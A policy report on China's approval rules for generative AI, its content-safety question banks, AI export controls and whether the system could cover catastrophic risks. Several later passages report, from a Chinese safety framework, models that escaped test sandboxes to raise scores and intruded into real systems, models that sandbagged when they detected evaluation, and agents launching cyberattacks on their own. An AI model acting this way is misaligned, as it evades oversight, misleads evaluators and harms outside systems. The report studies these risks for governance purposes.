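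Foreign companies have to go through the same process. In July 2026 regulators announced that Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features for its devices, had completed registration along with six other on-phone services, as Sina Tech's *关于发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026) shows. Apple had launched the features in the United States in October 2024. Registration may not have been the only cause of the delay, since Apple also had to find Chinese partners. The first registration covered phones, and Apple added tablets and laptops in November, according to a headline carried with Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

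### What Lantern has to pass

The tests come from a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), in force since 1 November 2025. It was developed from *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes that document as the benchmark for the safety assessment in the Interim Measures. The new standard is formally only a recommendation, but Pi and colleagues find that it works as the benchmark for registration.

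The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Content against "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, harmful false information |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Breach of copyright, disclosure of trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, harm to health |
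| Bad answers in sensitive services | 2 | Wrong or useless medical or financial information |

The start-up has to write at least 2,000 test questions that might draw out such content, with at least 50 for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the other 14. It also needs a bank of at least 500 questions that Lantern must refuse and another of at least 500 that it must answer. The second bank has to cover subjects including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, so a developer can't pass by making its chatbot refuse to discuss anything political. The start-up must update all three banks at least once a month. It must also keep a separate list of at least 10,000 keywords and update it every week.

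Suppose the start-up tests two versions of Lantern on the smallest samples that the standard allows:

| Test | Questions | Pass mark | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of the 31 risks, judged by people | 1,000 | At least 90% | 930 (93%) | 970 (97%) |
| The same, judged by software | 1,000 | At least 90% | 915 (91.5%) | 960 (96%) |
| Refusals of questions it must refuse | 300 | At least 95% | 290 (96.7%) | 299 (99.7%) |
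| Refusals of questions it must answer | 300 | At most 5% | 12 (4%) | 24 (8%) |

Version 1 passes all four tests. The engineers then make the model more cautious. Version 2 gives fewer bad answers but also refuses 24 harmless questions, perhaps about the Cultural Revolution or the customs of an ethnic minority. The limit is 15, so version 2 fails.

The 90 per cent threshold applies to the model's output before any filtering, and the questions are meant to be hard, so users should see far fewer than one bad answer in ten. The standard still allows some failures, which is reasonable for rude or politically awkward answers but would be much too lax for instructions on building a weapon.

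### What officials can learn about training

The standard also limits what training data a company can use. Before collecting data from a source, the company must check a sample, and if more than 5 per cent is "illegal and unhealthy" it must not collect from that source. If 120 of 2,000 sampled posts from a web forum fell into that category, the share would be 6 per cent and Lantern's developers could not use the forum. Companies must check the data again after collecting it.

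Next the company filters all the data and checks what is left. People review a random sample of at least 4,000 items of each kind, such as text or images, and at least 96 per cent must be clean. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, of which at least 98 per cent must be clean.

The company also needs records of where its data came from, who labelled it, and how it searched the model for hidden backdoors. A regulator who reads them will learn a good deal about how the company trained Lantern. But the standard does not require the company to state how much computing the training used, and officials would normally see the records only when the company was ready to launch. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter parts are, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how fast they release new models.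 Under the standard, the company should repeat the safety assessment in-house after an important update.

### Using another company's model

If the start-up had built Lantern on a model that another company had already registered, it could have used a simpler procedure. A service that directly calls a registered model, through a programming interface or otherwise, needs only an entry with the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The service must display the model's name and registration number. This procedure saves small companies a lot of work and means that the registered developer's safety measures apply across many services.

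The Interim Measures do not explicitly cover publishing an open-weight model's parameters, because their duties fall on whoever offers a service to the public. The Hangzhou start-up could apparently post its parameters online before Lantern had a number, and people abroad could download and run the model immediately. A Chinese company that built a public chatbot on the model would still need the CAC's permission to offer it. If the company had retrained the model first, the lighter procedure would probably not be enough, because the chatbot would no longer be directly calling the registered version.

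### How companies and scholars softened the rules

The CAC's first draft of the Interim Measures, from April 2023, was much stricter than the final text. Developers would have had to guarantee that their training data was true, accurate, objective and diverse. If a model produced banned content, they would have had three months to retrain it to prevent a recurrence. Every generative AI service offered to the public would have needed a security assessment, and the draft set its own fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan.

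Chinese companies and legal scholars objected that nobody could give such guarantees for a language model trained on much of the internet. In the final text, the CAC and six other bodies, including the planning agency, asked developers to take "effective measures" to improve their data. They dropped the three-month deadline and the separate fines, limited the assessment to services that could shape opinion or mobilise people, and added the exemption for research and internal use. We don't know which objection led to which change, and the leadership was in any case trying to reassure private business in the summer of 2023.

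The technical standard changed less. Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* reports that an October 2023 draft required companies to blacklist any data source with more than 5 per cent bad content. The 2025 standard omits the blacklist but still bars companies from using any source above the 5 per cent limit.

Companies including DeepSeek, MiniMax, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei Cloud also helped to write the standard, alongside universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. This gives officials technical knowledge they may lack, and the companies can keep out requirements they could not meet. A limit on training itself would threaten the companies' business far more than a question bank does, so they would have a much stronger reason to weaken it.

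### Labels on what Lantern produces

Since 1 September 2025, AI services in China have had to label what they generate in two ways. The first label must be visible or audible, such as a line of text on an image or a spoken notice in an audio clip. The second is hidden in the file's metadata and identifies the company and the piece of content. If a user asks for an image without the visible label, Lantern's owner may provide it, but must explain the user's responsibilities and keep a record for at least six months.

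Social media platforms must check uploaded files for the hidden label and, if they find it, tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If there is no label but the user says AI made the content, they must mark it as possibly AI-generated. If they detect only traces of AI, they must mark it as suspected. App stores must ask developers whether their apps generate content with AI and check the labelling of those that do. The CAC can enforce these rules through its existing permission system, because companies now submit their labelling plans with their other paperwork.

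The CAC and four other agencies extended the system again in April 2026 to AI companions and other services that imitate human personalities (GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026)). The new rules took effect in July, according to the law firm Merits & Tree, and by the end of October the CAC had registered at least one such service.

### How many have passed

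The figures for the end of 2025 are from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and the later ones are from the CAC's November announcement.

| | End of 2025 | 31 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with generative AI registration | 748 | 1,245 |
| Services with a local entry, built on a registered model | 435 | 955 |

The CAC registered 497 services in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in the whole of 2025. Local entries more than doubled. According to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity and Industrial* (2026), Beijing had about 30 per cent of the registered models in January. The CAC lists the services that pass but doesn't publish how many fail, so the totals can't show how strict the tests are.

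The register of algorithms is much larger. Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 algorithms from 3,787 organisations by November 2025, and about 87 per cent of them involved generative AI. Three-quarters of the organisations had filed only one. Tencent had filed the most, with 33, followed by ByteDance with 23. DeepSeek had filed two, the first appearing in June 2024, seven months before the company became famous. Some cities pay companies to file, with Shenzhen offering up to 1 million yuan per algorithm, so the total probably overstates how many algorithms matter to the public.

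### A British register for comparison

Pi and colleagues compared the Chinese system with Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, under which government bodies publish details of the algorithms they use. The standard has been mandatory for central government since February 2024 and had about 80 records by 2025. Nobody checks the entries before publication, and a department that fails to register a tool can still use it.

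British records can give the public far more detail about a particular algorithm than the Chinese register, which lists little more than a name, a purpose and a number. The record for a police tool that assessed the risk of domestic abuse listed 46 risk factors. It also said an impact assessment would be done before the tool went into use, but by 2025 the police had not added one. They had put the tool on hold without updating the record, and the researchers learned of this from other sources. The Chinese regulator, however, receives detailed technical papers and can keep a product off the market.

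The comparison is useful mainly because it separates transparency from control. A register can inform the public without giving anyone the power to stop a product, as in Britain, or give officials that power while telling the public little, as in China. The comparison is based on official documents and published entries, so it describes how the two systems are meant to work. The researchers had to download the Chinese entries as Word documents and compile them by hand, but on 9 November 2026 the CAC opened a single website for generative AI, algorithm and deep synthesis filings, which it says will also make them easier for the public to look up.

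### What happens to services that skip the process

Many companies seem to have launched AI products without permission or without meeting the rules. In April 2026 the CAC began a campaign against "chaos" in AI applications. Its first targets included unregistered models, weak content filters, poisoned training data and missing labels. Xinhua reported that by early July officials had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and software agents, and removed over 6 million pieces of content. They had also taken down nine open-source datasets. In the same months Huawei's app store added a check for registration and labels.

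The second phase focused on content people made with AI. By 2 September officials had removed another 5.61 million items and acted against 49,000 accounts and more than 2,400 websites and apps, according to Xinhua. Examples included fake disaster footage, videos that put celebrities' faces on other people, and crude remakes of classic novels. Companies that refused to correct violations faced warnings, fines, removal from app stores or closure.

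These figures come from the CAC, which has an incentive to look active. It did not say how many of the 14,000 products lacked registration, how many broke content rules, or how many came back under another name. Still, the campaign suggests that the permission system depends a good deal on app stores and platforms, which can block products that need to reach the public.

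## What has Beijing ordered AI companies to do since 2025, and did they obey?

Since 2025 Beijing has made Meta give up an AI start-up it had already bought, required companies to register advanced AI technology before sending it abroad, and told large internet groups to stop buying some of Nvidia's chips. The companies that outsiders can observe appear to have obeyed, within a week in the easiest case and after more than three months in the hardest. These orders restrict who may own, receive or supply AI technology, but none of them limits how capable a model may become.

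### How Manus left China

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as coding or market research with little supervision. Butterfly Effect, a company founded in 2022 with offices in Beijing and Wuhan, launched it in March 2025. Butterfly Effect ran the agent on Western models instead of training its own (Crellin, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*, 2026). Manus's annual revenue passed $100 million within eight months, according to China Money Network's *Tencent Enters Talks to Acquire Manus After Meta’s Deal Falls Through* (2026).

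In April 2025 the American venture capital firm Benchmark invested $75 million in Manus. That summer Manus closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff there and moved to Singapore, where it re-incorporated its parent company. According to Crellin, the move avoided both American restrictions on investing in Chinese AI firms and Chinese rules on sending intellectual property and capital abroad. People in the industry call this "Singapore-washing".

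Meta bought Manus on 29 December 2025 for a reported $2 billion or more. It promised that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China.

### The order to undo the sale

Several Chinese ministries intervened less than two weeks after Meta's acquisition of Manus became public, according to the magazine Nanfengchuang's *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026). In January 2026 the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) opened a formal investigation under export control law. It had to decide whether a team of engineers and their know-how could count as an export, which no country has settled, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* (2026).

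The planning agency, the NDRC, took a different legal route. In March it called the co-founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from Singapore to Beijing and questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules. The authorities then told them they could not leave China. On 27 April the NDRC's foreign investment review office prohibited the investment and told the parties to withdraw the deal. The office cited "laws and regulations" without naming any, and did not explain why a Chinese agency could undo the sale of a Singapore company to an American one.

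Meta answered that the purchase had "complied fully with applicable law", but that it expected "an appropriate resolution". By June some of the original investors, including Tencent, were planning to buy Manus back for $2 billion, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). By July Meta had separated its operations from Manus and stopped sharing data with it, China Money Network reports.

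On 11 August Manus told users that it would delete some of the data they had created since Meta bought the company, and gave them until 23 August to make copies. Manus attributed the deletion to "regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world", according to the notice quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). The same month, Manus announced that it was independent again. *Manus returns to China's AI agent race with US$500 million reset* (Yu, 2026) reports that the company had $500 million in new funding by October.

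### Why Meta gave in

Beijing had no direct power over Meta's headquarters in California, and China already blocks Meta's consumer apps. But Meta would have owned a start-up whose chief executive and chief scientist could not leave China to work for it. Meta also earns a lot from Chinese companies that advertise to customers abroad. Meta has not explained its reasons, but the founders' exit bans probably mattered more than the legal argument. It is unclear whether officials have since lifted the bans.

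Obeying was also fairly cheap for Meta, which lost an acquisition but got its money back if the buyers paid the $2 billion under discussion. If Beijing ordered a developer not to train a model, nobody would compensate the developer.

The evidence of compliance is better here than for most orders to Chinese technology firms, because Manus had to tell its users what was happening and Meta had no reason to flatter Beijing. However, nobody outside Meta can check what its engineers learned from Manus in the four months before the order, and no order could remove that knowledge.

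The case shows that a company can move its headquarters, parent company and most of its work out of China and still be within Beijing's reach. This matters for an AI restraint order because developers might try to continue their work abroad. But Beijing's intervention worked partly because two founders living in Singapore went to Beijing when officials summoned them. Founders summoned in future will know what happened to Xiao and Ji, and some may refuse to go.

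The timing is less encouraging, because officials needed four months to issue an order even though Meta had announced the purchase publicly. Manus's notice to users came fifteen weeks after that. A developer could finish a large training run in that time. Manus was also not a frontier developer, and the order changed its owner while the company kept improving the same product.

### The talks about keeping models at home

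While investors were negotiating over Manus, MOFCOM was considering a much wider restriction. From June 2026 it held closed meetings with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about foreign access to China's most advanced models. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), Reuters reported in July that the talks covered even unreleased models.

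Chinese officials considered limiting foreigners' ability to download a model's parameters while still letting them use the model online, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. They also considered limiting the transfer of important training data. The options ranged from light registration requirements for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, which stressed that officials had decided nothing.

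Companies therefore had no order to obey in July. But the talks show that officials can convene the main developers quickly, and that the developers have a chance to influence the result. The October draft was much less strict on downloads than the strictest July option. Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a post by a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, quotes two Beijing lawyers who took part in the consultations. They recalled that some of the technical limits had kept changing since the first draft, and that the published version reflected many of the companies' concerns.

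### What is in force and what is still a draft

On 16 October 2026 MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48, which does two separate things that some news reports treated as one.

First, it proposes additions to China's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The text MOFCOM (商务部, 2026) published lists 40 technologies, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. The AI group covers large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The ministries want to ban the export of 14 technologies and require licences for the other 26. The public could comment until 15 November. There was no sign of a final list by early December, so these bans and licences do not seem to apply yet.

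Second, it created a duty to register, which took effect the same day. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, a company must register on MOFCOM's website before it exports any technology on the draft list, even if the export had already begun. This applies when the company does one of the following:

- transfers ownership of the technology abroad, for example by selling a patent;
- licenses technology from China for use abroad;
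- comes under a foreign owner or controller, if it holds such technology;
- does anything else for which MOFCOM has told it to register.

The company mainly has to state who is sending and receiving the technology, where it is going, what it is for and what it is worth. The announcement lists no grounds for refusing a registration, so registration is legally closer to a notification than a licence. Still, a company would be unwise to go ahead if MOFCOM objected.

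Officials seem to have written the third item on the list with Manus in mind. In January MOFCOM had to argue that selling a company amounted to exporting its technology. The ministry now has a rule that treats a change of control as a technology export, so a company like Manus would have to tell it before a sale if the company's technology was on the list. Nanfengchuang also describes the case as an important reason for the new controls.

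The draft list would ban exports of AI that writes and alters malicious code, and would restrict exports of AI that helps find software vulnerabilities. MOFCOM's spokesperson gave security reasons for the AI part of the list in a question-and-answer session that CCTV News published. For instance, the spokesperson said hostile groups could use the malicious-code technology to attack power networks or government systems.

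### Which models count

The draft has several tests for large models. A company could not export a model of any size trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive class in Chinese data law, and would need a licence to export one trained on "important data", the next class down.

For other models, size and ability decide. According to Nanfengchuang, the core technology of a large model would need a licence if the model met any one of these conditions:

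- training took at least 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros);
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its capabilities rank among the top ten in the world.

These tests would cover most of China's best models. Nanfengchuang puts Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 above 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. It is unclear whose ranking officials would use. A model could also need a licence in May but not in July because two American rivals had overtaken it.

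The draft sets separate tests for agents. One is whether an agent can choose correctly among 200 or more outside tools at least 90 per cent of the time and reliably combine several of them. Another concerns systems in which at least 60 agents work together. The draft would ban the export of high-performing agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. It also covers technology for connecting and managing 10,000 or more AI chips, so a company would need a licence to build a complete data centre of that size for a Gulf state.

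The export rules depend on how a company supplies a model as well as on the model's size. Selling online access through an app, website or programming interface is exempt, as is putting a light version on a user's own device. Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers counts as an export, according to Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), but a company that runs the model in its own cloud abroad could get an automatic licence.

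The controls are similarly light for open-weight models. They don't cover models whose parameters are already public, and future open-weight releases would qualify for automatic licences, according to 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). MOFCOM's spokesperson said automatic licensing is close to letting companies export as soon as they file.

### Two models on either side of the line

Suppose a company in Shanghai has two new models, Small with 1.9 trillion parameters and Large with 2.1 trillion. Neither used important or core data, and neither ranks in the world's top ten.

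Both are "mixture of experts" models, which use only some of their parameters at a time, in this case 100 billion. The company trained each on 30 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per active parameter per token:

```
6 × 100 billion × 30 trillion = 1.8 × 10^25 operations
```

That is less than a fifth of the computing threshold, so neither model meets that test. The company would have to train on about 167 trillion tokens to reach 10^26. Models built this way will usually meet the parameter test long before the computing test.

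Large is over the 2 trillion line and Small is under it. If the draft became final unchanged, the catalogue would treat them like this:

| What the company wants to do | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Sell access online to customers abroad | No licence | No licence |
| Install the model on a foreign bank's servers | No licence | Licence |
| Run it in the company's own cloud abroad | No licence | Automatic licence |
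| Publish the parameters for anyone to download | No licence | Automatic licence |
| Sell the rights to a foreign buyer | No licence | Licence |
| Train a model ten times as large in China | No licence | No licence |

While the interim rule is in force, the company has to register Large before licensing or selling the technology abroad. It does not have to register Small, but the NDRC could still block the sale of the whole company, as it did with Manus.

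The draft restricts giving Large to one bank more tightly than giving it to everyone. Once the company had published the parameters under an automatic licence, the bank could download them without the company exporting anything to it. This makes sense if the aim is to stop a rival from acquiring Chinese technology exclusively while Chinese models spread around the world, but much less sense as protection against catastrophic risk, because nobody can recall parameters after publication.

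The exceptions for open releases might be narrower in practice than they look on paper. MOFCOM could delay an "automatic" licence, or decide that a model with dangerous cyber capabilities falls under one of the bans. The July talks suggest that at least some officials wanted that option.

### Who registered, and how anyone knows

On 22 October, six days after the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and could release models openly and license them abroad. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) called this state approval, which goes further than the text of the announcement.

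MiniMax's registration covered some recent models and some it had not yet released, according to 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026). MOFCOM therefore learned of at least one model before the public did. A government would need such notice to delay a release.

The evidence that the two companies registered comes from a post by an account tied to state television, written to persuade readers that China was not closing itself off. When *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) described the post, neither company had answered Reuters' questions, and The Next Web had not verified it. The claim is probably true, because the companies could easily contradict it if it were false, and both benefit from looking respectable to foreign customers.

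That benefit also explains the speed of registration. A start-up founder told 财联社 that smaller companies had previously had to guess what the rules allowed and had held back abroad to be safe. Registration required some paperwork from DeepSeek and MiniMax and gave them official cover for something they wanted to do anyway. It shows that the companies will report to MOFCOM when asked, but not whether they would have given up a release if ordered to.

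MOFCOM can easily spot a failure to register when a developer publishes a large model, because it can compare the release with its own records. A private transfer is harder to detect. An engineer could copy a model's parameters to a subsidiary in Singapore in an afternoon without anything going through customs.

### Chips and resellers

Beijing has also restricted which chips Chinese developers may buy. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, which Nvidia had designed for China to comply with American export rules. Some of the companies had planned to buy tens of thousands. The newspaper's unnamed sources said the companies told their suppliers to stop work. By May 2026 Jordamøn (2026), who writes an AI newsletter, was describing Beijing as blocking chips that Washington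 had spent years deciding whether to sell.

Of these orders, this one comes closest to requiring a real sacrifice, since Chinese developers are short of computing power and Nvidia's chips are easier to train on than most Chinese ones. It is also fairly easy to enforce, because chips pass through customs, few companies sell them, and a sudden drop in sales shows up in Nvidia's accounts. But the companies could still use chips they already owned or rent others abroad, and officials wanted them to buy from Huawei and other Chinese suppliers. If the order slowed anyone's training, Beijing accepted that in order to build up its own chip industry.

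In August 2026 the authorities acted against businesses that resold access to foreign AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China, so customers there depend on resellers. A reseller can be very small and reopen under another name, which makes compliance harder to judge than at a company like Alibaba.

### A computing threshold that leaves training alone

Announcement No. 48 introduced a figure of 10^26 operations into Chinese policy. Officials proposed using it to separate the largest models from the rest by the computing that went into them, and the leading companies helped draft the list. If Beijing ever wanted to limit training, it could start from that figure instead of inventing a definition in a crisis.

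For now the threshold matters only when technology leaves China. The Shanghai company could train a model with ten times that much computing and offer it worldwide through a website without an export licence. It would need the CAC's approval to offer the model to the public in China, but the CAC sets no upper limit on a model's abilities. The main items on MOFCOM's registration form do not include the computing used for training, and a company fills in the form after it has something to export.

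For the export rule to become a limit on training, companies would at least have to report each run before it began, and someone would need the power to refuse it. Reporting runs in advance would be a modest extension of what DeepSeek and MiniMax have apparently just done. Companies would find the power to refuse far harder to accept, because every order so far has left them free to build the strongest model they can. Compliance Week, a trade publication, sees "little evidence of a halt" in China's approach and expects officials to speed up development at home while controlling how the results reach the rest of the world.

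## Could the approval system for content be used against catastrophic risks?

Some researchers think officials could use the approval system against catastrophic risks, such as AI help with weapons or large cyberattacks, by adding new tests. Beijing could then quickly delay a dangerous product. But the CAC examines a model only when it is about to reach the public, so the system would do much less about a dangerous model that a company kept to itself. The published tests also can't show whether a model is dangerous.

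### The argument for reuse

Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, made an early version of this argument in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers in 2024 and thought that if the approval procedure worked as a licence, it might become "a more formidable instrument for governing future frontier AI risks". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) makes a fuller case. It accepts that the rules mainly target content, but describes the testing and monitoring requirements as "a foundation that could be extended" to more severe threats. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* adds that regulators already enforce content rules far more onerous than frontier safety rules would be, so they must have the authority and capacity to enforce frontier safety rules too.

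The argument has these premises:

- Officials can block a service before the public gets it.
- They already have people who test models.
- They have a register of developers and products.
- Developers are used to complying.
- The CAC could add a test for, say, help with biological weapons by changing a technical standard, without a new law.

There is good evidence that officials can tighten the tests informally. NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services, says provincial CAC offices often ask for more than the written standard. It advises developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 test questions, although the standard requires 2,000, as Bit Wise reports in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*. One of the lawyers said of the whole procedure that "practice started first" and that formal law might follow.

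But officials dropped frontier risks when they turned the technical document of February 2024 into a national standard. In the document, they had told developers to pay attention to long-term risks, including models that deceive people, copy themselves, write malware or help to make biological or chemical weapons, but had set no tests for them. The draft standard that followed in May left the passage out, and none of the 31 risks in the final version is a dangerous capability of this kind. The drafters may have thought such risks belonged in a separate document, since a national framework on AI safety came out that September.

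### The approval comes after training

Accidents could happen while a company is still training a model or using it internally, before it applies to the CAC for approval. The standards committee TC260 describes reported cases in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), including models that broke out of an isolated test environment to improve their scores and intruded into real systems outside. An approval required only at launch would not have prevented those intrusions.

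Supporters of reuse can reply that blocking a launch would keep the model from most terrorists and criminals, who need access to it before they can misuse it. They can add that a company that expects a refusal has less reason to spend money on training a dangerous model. Both arguments are weaker if the company can make money abroad or publish the model's parameters, because neither requires the CAC's approval.

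The CAC could not change the exemption for research and internal use by revising a standard, because the exemption is in the Interim Measures. The agencies that issued the Measures would have to amend them or write a new rule.

### What a question bank measures

The CAC's question banks show how a model usually behaves, but to judge a dangerous ability, officials need to know what the model can do when someone deliberately tries to draw that ability out. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) distinguishes between checking the content a model generates and assessing whether the model makes a biological weapon easier to build. To test the second, researchers might give two groups of biology students the same harmless laboratory problem, let only one group use the model, and compare their results.

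Bit Wise also notes that the question-bank tests do not require red-teaming, in which testers try to trick a model into giving forbidden answers. China has a separate machine-learning standard that calls for providers to simulate attacks, including attacks by someone with full control of the model's internals. Officials could build on this method, but a model that resists attacks may still have dangerous abilities.

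Developers may also learn only to pass the test, because they write the question banks, run the tests and know the pass marks. Officials could use questions that companies have not seen, and the CAC's own tests before approval may already include some. Outsiders don't know what those tests cover, though the insiders Bit Wise interviewed all expected them to prioritize content. Secret questions would stop developers from rehearsing the answers, but the model itself might still distort the result. TC260 cites reports of models that detected they were being evaluated and deliberately performed worse.

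Companies that routinely comply with the content rules may still fight limits on dangerous capabilities, because the content rules are fairly easy to satisfy. If a chatbot gives a bad political answer, the company can improve its filter or train it further in when to refuse. Correcting a model that is too good at finding software flaws might mean removing an ability that customers want, since programmers need the same skill to repair their own software.

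### Who could do the testing?

Most of the CAC's experience is with speech. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) identifies control of political content as the main driver of China's binding AI rules. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns foreigners not to assume that Chinese officials share their understanding of "safety". The Chinese word, *anquan*, covers both safety and security, and sample questions sold as a supplement to the standard treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

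The CAC could get help from other bodies, and lawyers told Bit Wise that the agency had already outsourced some model tests. The national computer emergency response centre, the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, Huawei and Alibaba Cloud all helped write TC260's January 2026 draft guide to the safe use of AI. These organisations know a good deal about software flaws. None of the guide's listed drafters specialises in biological or chemical weapons, so the CAC would have to look elsewhere for that expertise.

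The approval system would also need enough testers. One lawyer said in 2024 that the CAC was struggling with the number of applications and might reserve its thorough procedure for high-risk models. The CAC had approved 190 models by that August and more than six times as many by October 2026. Running extra tests on only the strongest models from about a dozen frontier developers would be much less work.

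### A model that finds software flaws

Suppose the Hangzhou start-up behind the chatbot Lantern trains a successor, Lantern 2, that can find unknown flaws in common software and write code to exploit them. Such a model is realistic. According to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, the American developer Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but considered it too destabilising for cybersecurity to release to the public.

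| Stage | What the CAC would see | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Nothing | That the model exists |
| Use inside the company | Nothing | Staff using it to search other companies' software for flaws |
| Algorithm filing | The model's type and purpose, and a self-assessment | How good it is at hacking |
| The company's own tests | Scores on the question banks; training-data records | Any ability that the questions don't cover |
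| The CAC's tests | Answers given to officials through a test account | What the model can do with hacking tools and days to work |
| Public launch | Complaints, and changes that the company reports | Users who quietly get round the refusals |
| Publication of the parameters | The same files as everyone else | Who removes the refusals, and what they do next |

An official might happen to ask about hacking, but refusals don't show how well a model can hack, which is what matters here. Suppose a tester asks Lantern 2 fifty times for code to break into a hospital's network. It refuses every time and scores 100 per cent, as does the much weaker original Lantern. Security engineers then switch off the refusals, connect both models to the usual tools and give each fifty programs with one hidden flaw apiece. Lantern finds three of the flaws and Lantern 2 finds forty.

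The CAC could probably demand such a test as part of its security assessment, and the start-up would have little choice but to comply if it wanted to launch in China. But the standard sets no score at which approval should be refused. Officials would have to decide whether forty flaws out of fifty was too many, while the company argued that its customers needed the model for defence.

### What the national framework adds

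TC260 has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, under the CAC's guidance. The framework lists risks and countermeasures. The second version, published in 2025, was the first to discuss catastrophic risks in some depth. According to Sheehan and Singer, it warned that extremists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and told developers to keep sensitive material on these weapons out of their training data. To guard against loss of control, it proposed circuit breakers and a "one-click" way to stop a system in extreme situations.

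The 2025 version also covered open-weight models, which criminals could retrain for their own purposes. Sheehan and Singer found the proposed remedy unsatisfying because it only called for closer assessment of flaws that spread from these models. Chinese experts still considered the new material important. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called the new aim of keeping AI under human control a "major leap" (China Daily, 2025).

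TC260 published Framework 3.0 on 14 September 2026. The new version describes AI agents that start cyberattacks on their own to finish a legitimate task, and models that hide their real abilities from testers. It notes that the safety mechanisms of open models can be removed and that their developers can't repair every copy. It also raises the possibility that self-improving AI could develop beyond human prediction and control. The drafters included the CAC's own data and technology centre, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), so some of the regulator's technical staff have worked on these risks.

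The framework's principles include a commitment to study common rules for catastrophic risks, but the same paragraph makes promoting AI innovation the "first priority". An official could therefore cite the framework either to delay Lantern 2 or to approve it.

### Is any of it binding?

The framework is not binding, but regulators may still use it as a benchmark, Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar in Beijing, said in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would. Within four months of the first framework, TC260 produced a draft plan of the standards the framework needed, and some of these, on labelling AI content, are now in force. Ten days after the second framework, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks.

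The closest thing to a binding rule on frontier risks is a planned mandatory safety standard for AI agents. The national standards authority approved work on it in July 2026, according to the Chinese industry digest *网信产业动态周报* (2026). It would be legally stronger than the recommended standard for content. It is not yet known whether the standard will test for dangerous abilities or mostly for ordinary faults, such as an agent spending a user's money by mistake.

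| Text | Frontier risks covered | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI standard, in force November 2025 | None among its 31 risks | Recommended, but companies need to meet it for approval |
| Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Weapons, loss of control, misuse of open models | Guidance |
| Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Also autonomous cyberattacks and models that deceive testers | Guidance |
| Agent safety standard, begun July 2026 | Not yet known | Mandatory once in force |
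| Industry safety commitments, 2024 and 2025 | Prevention of frontier risks, added in 2025 | Voluntary |

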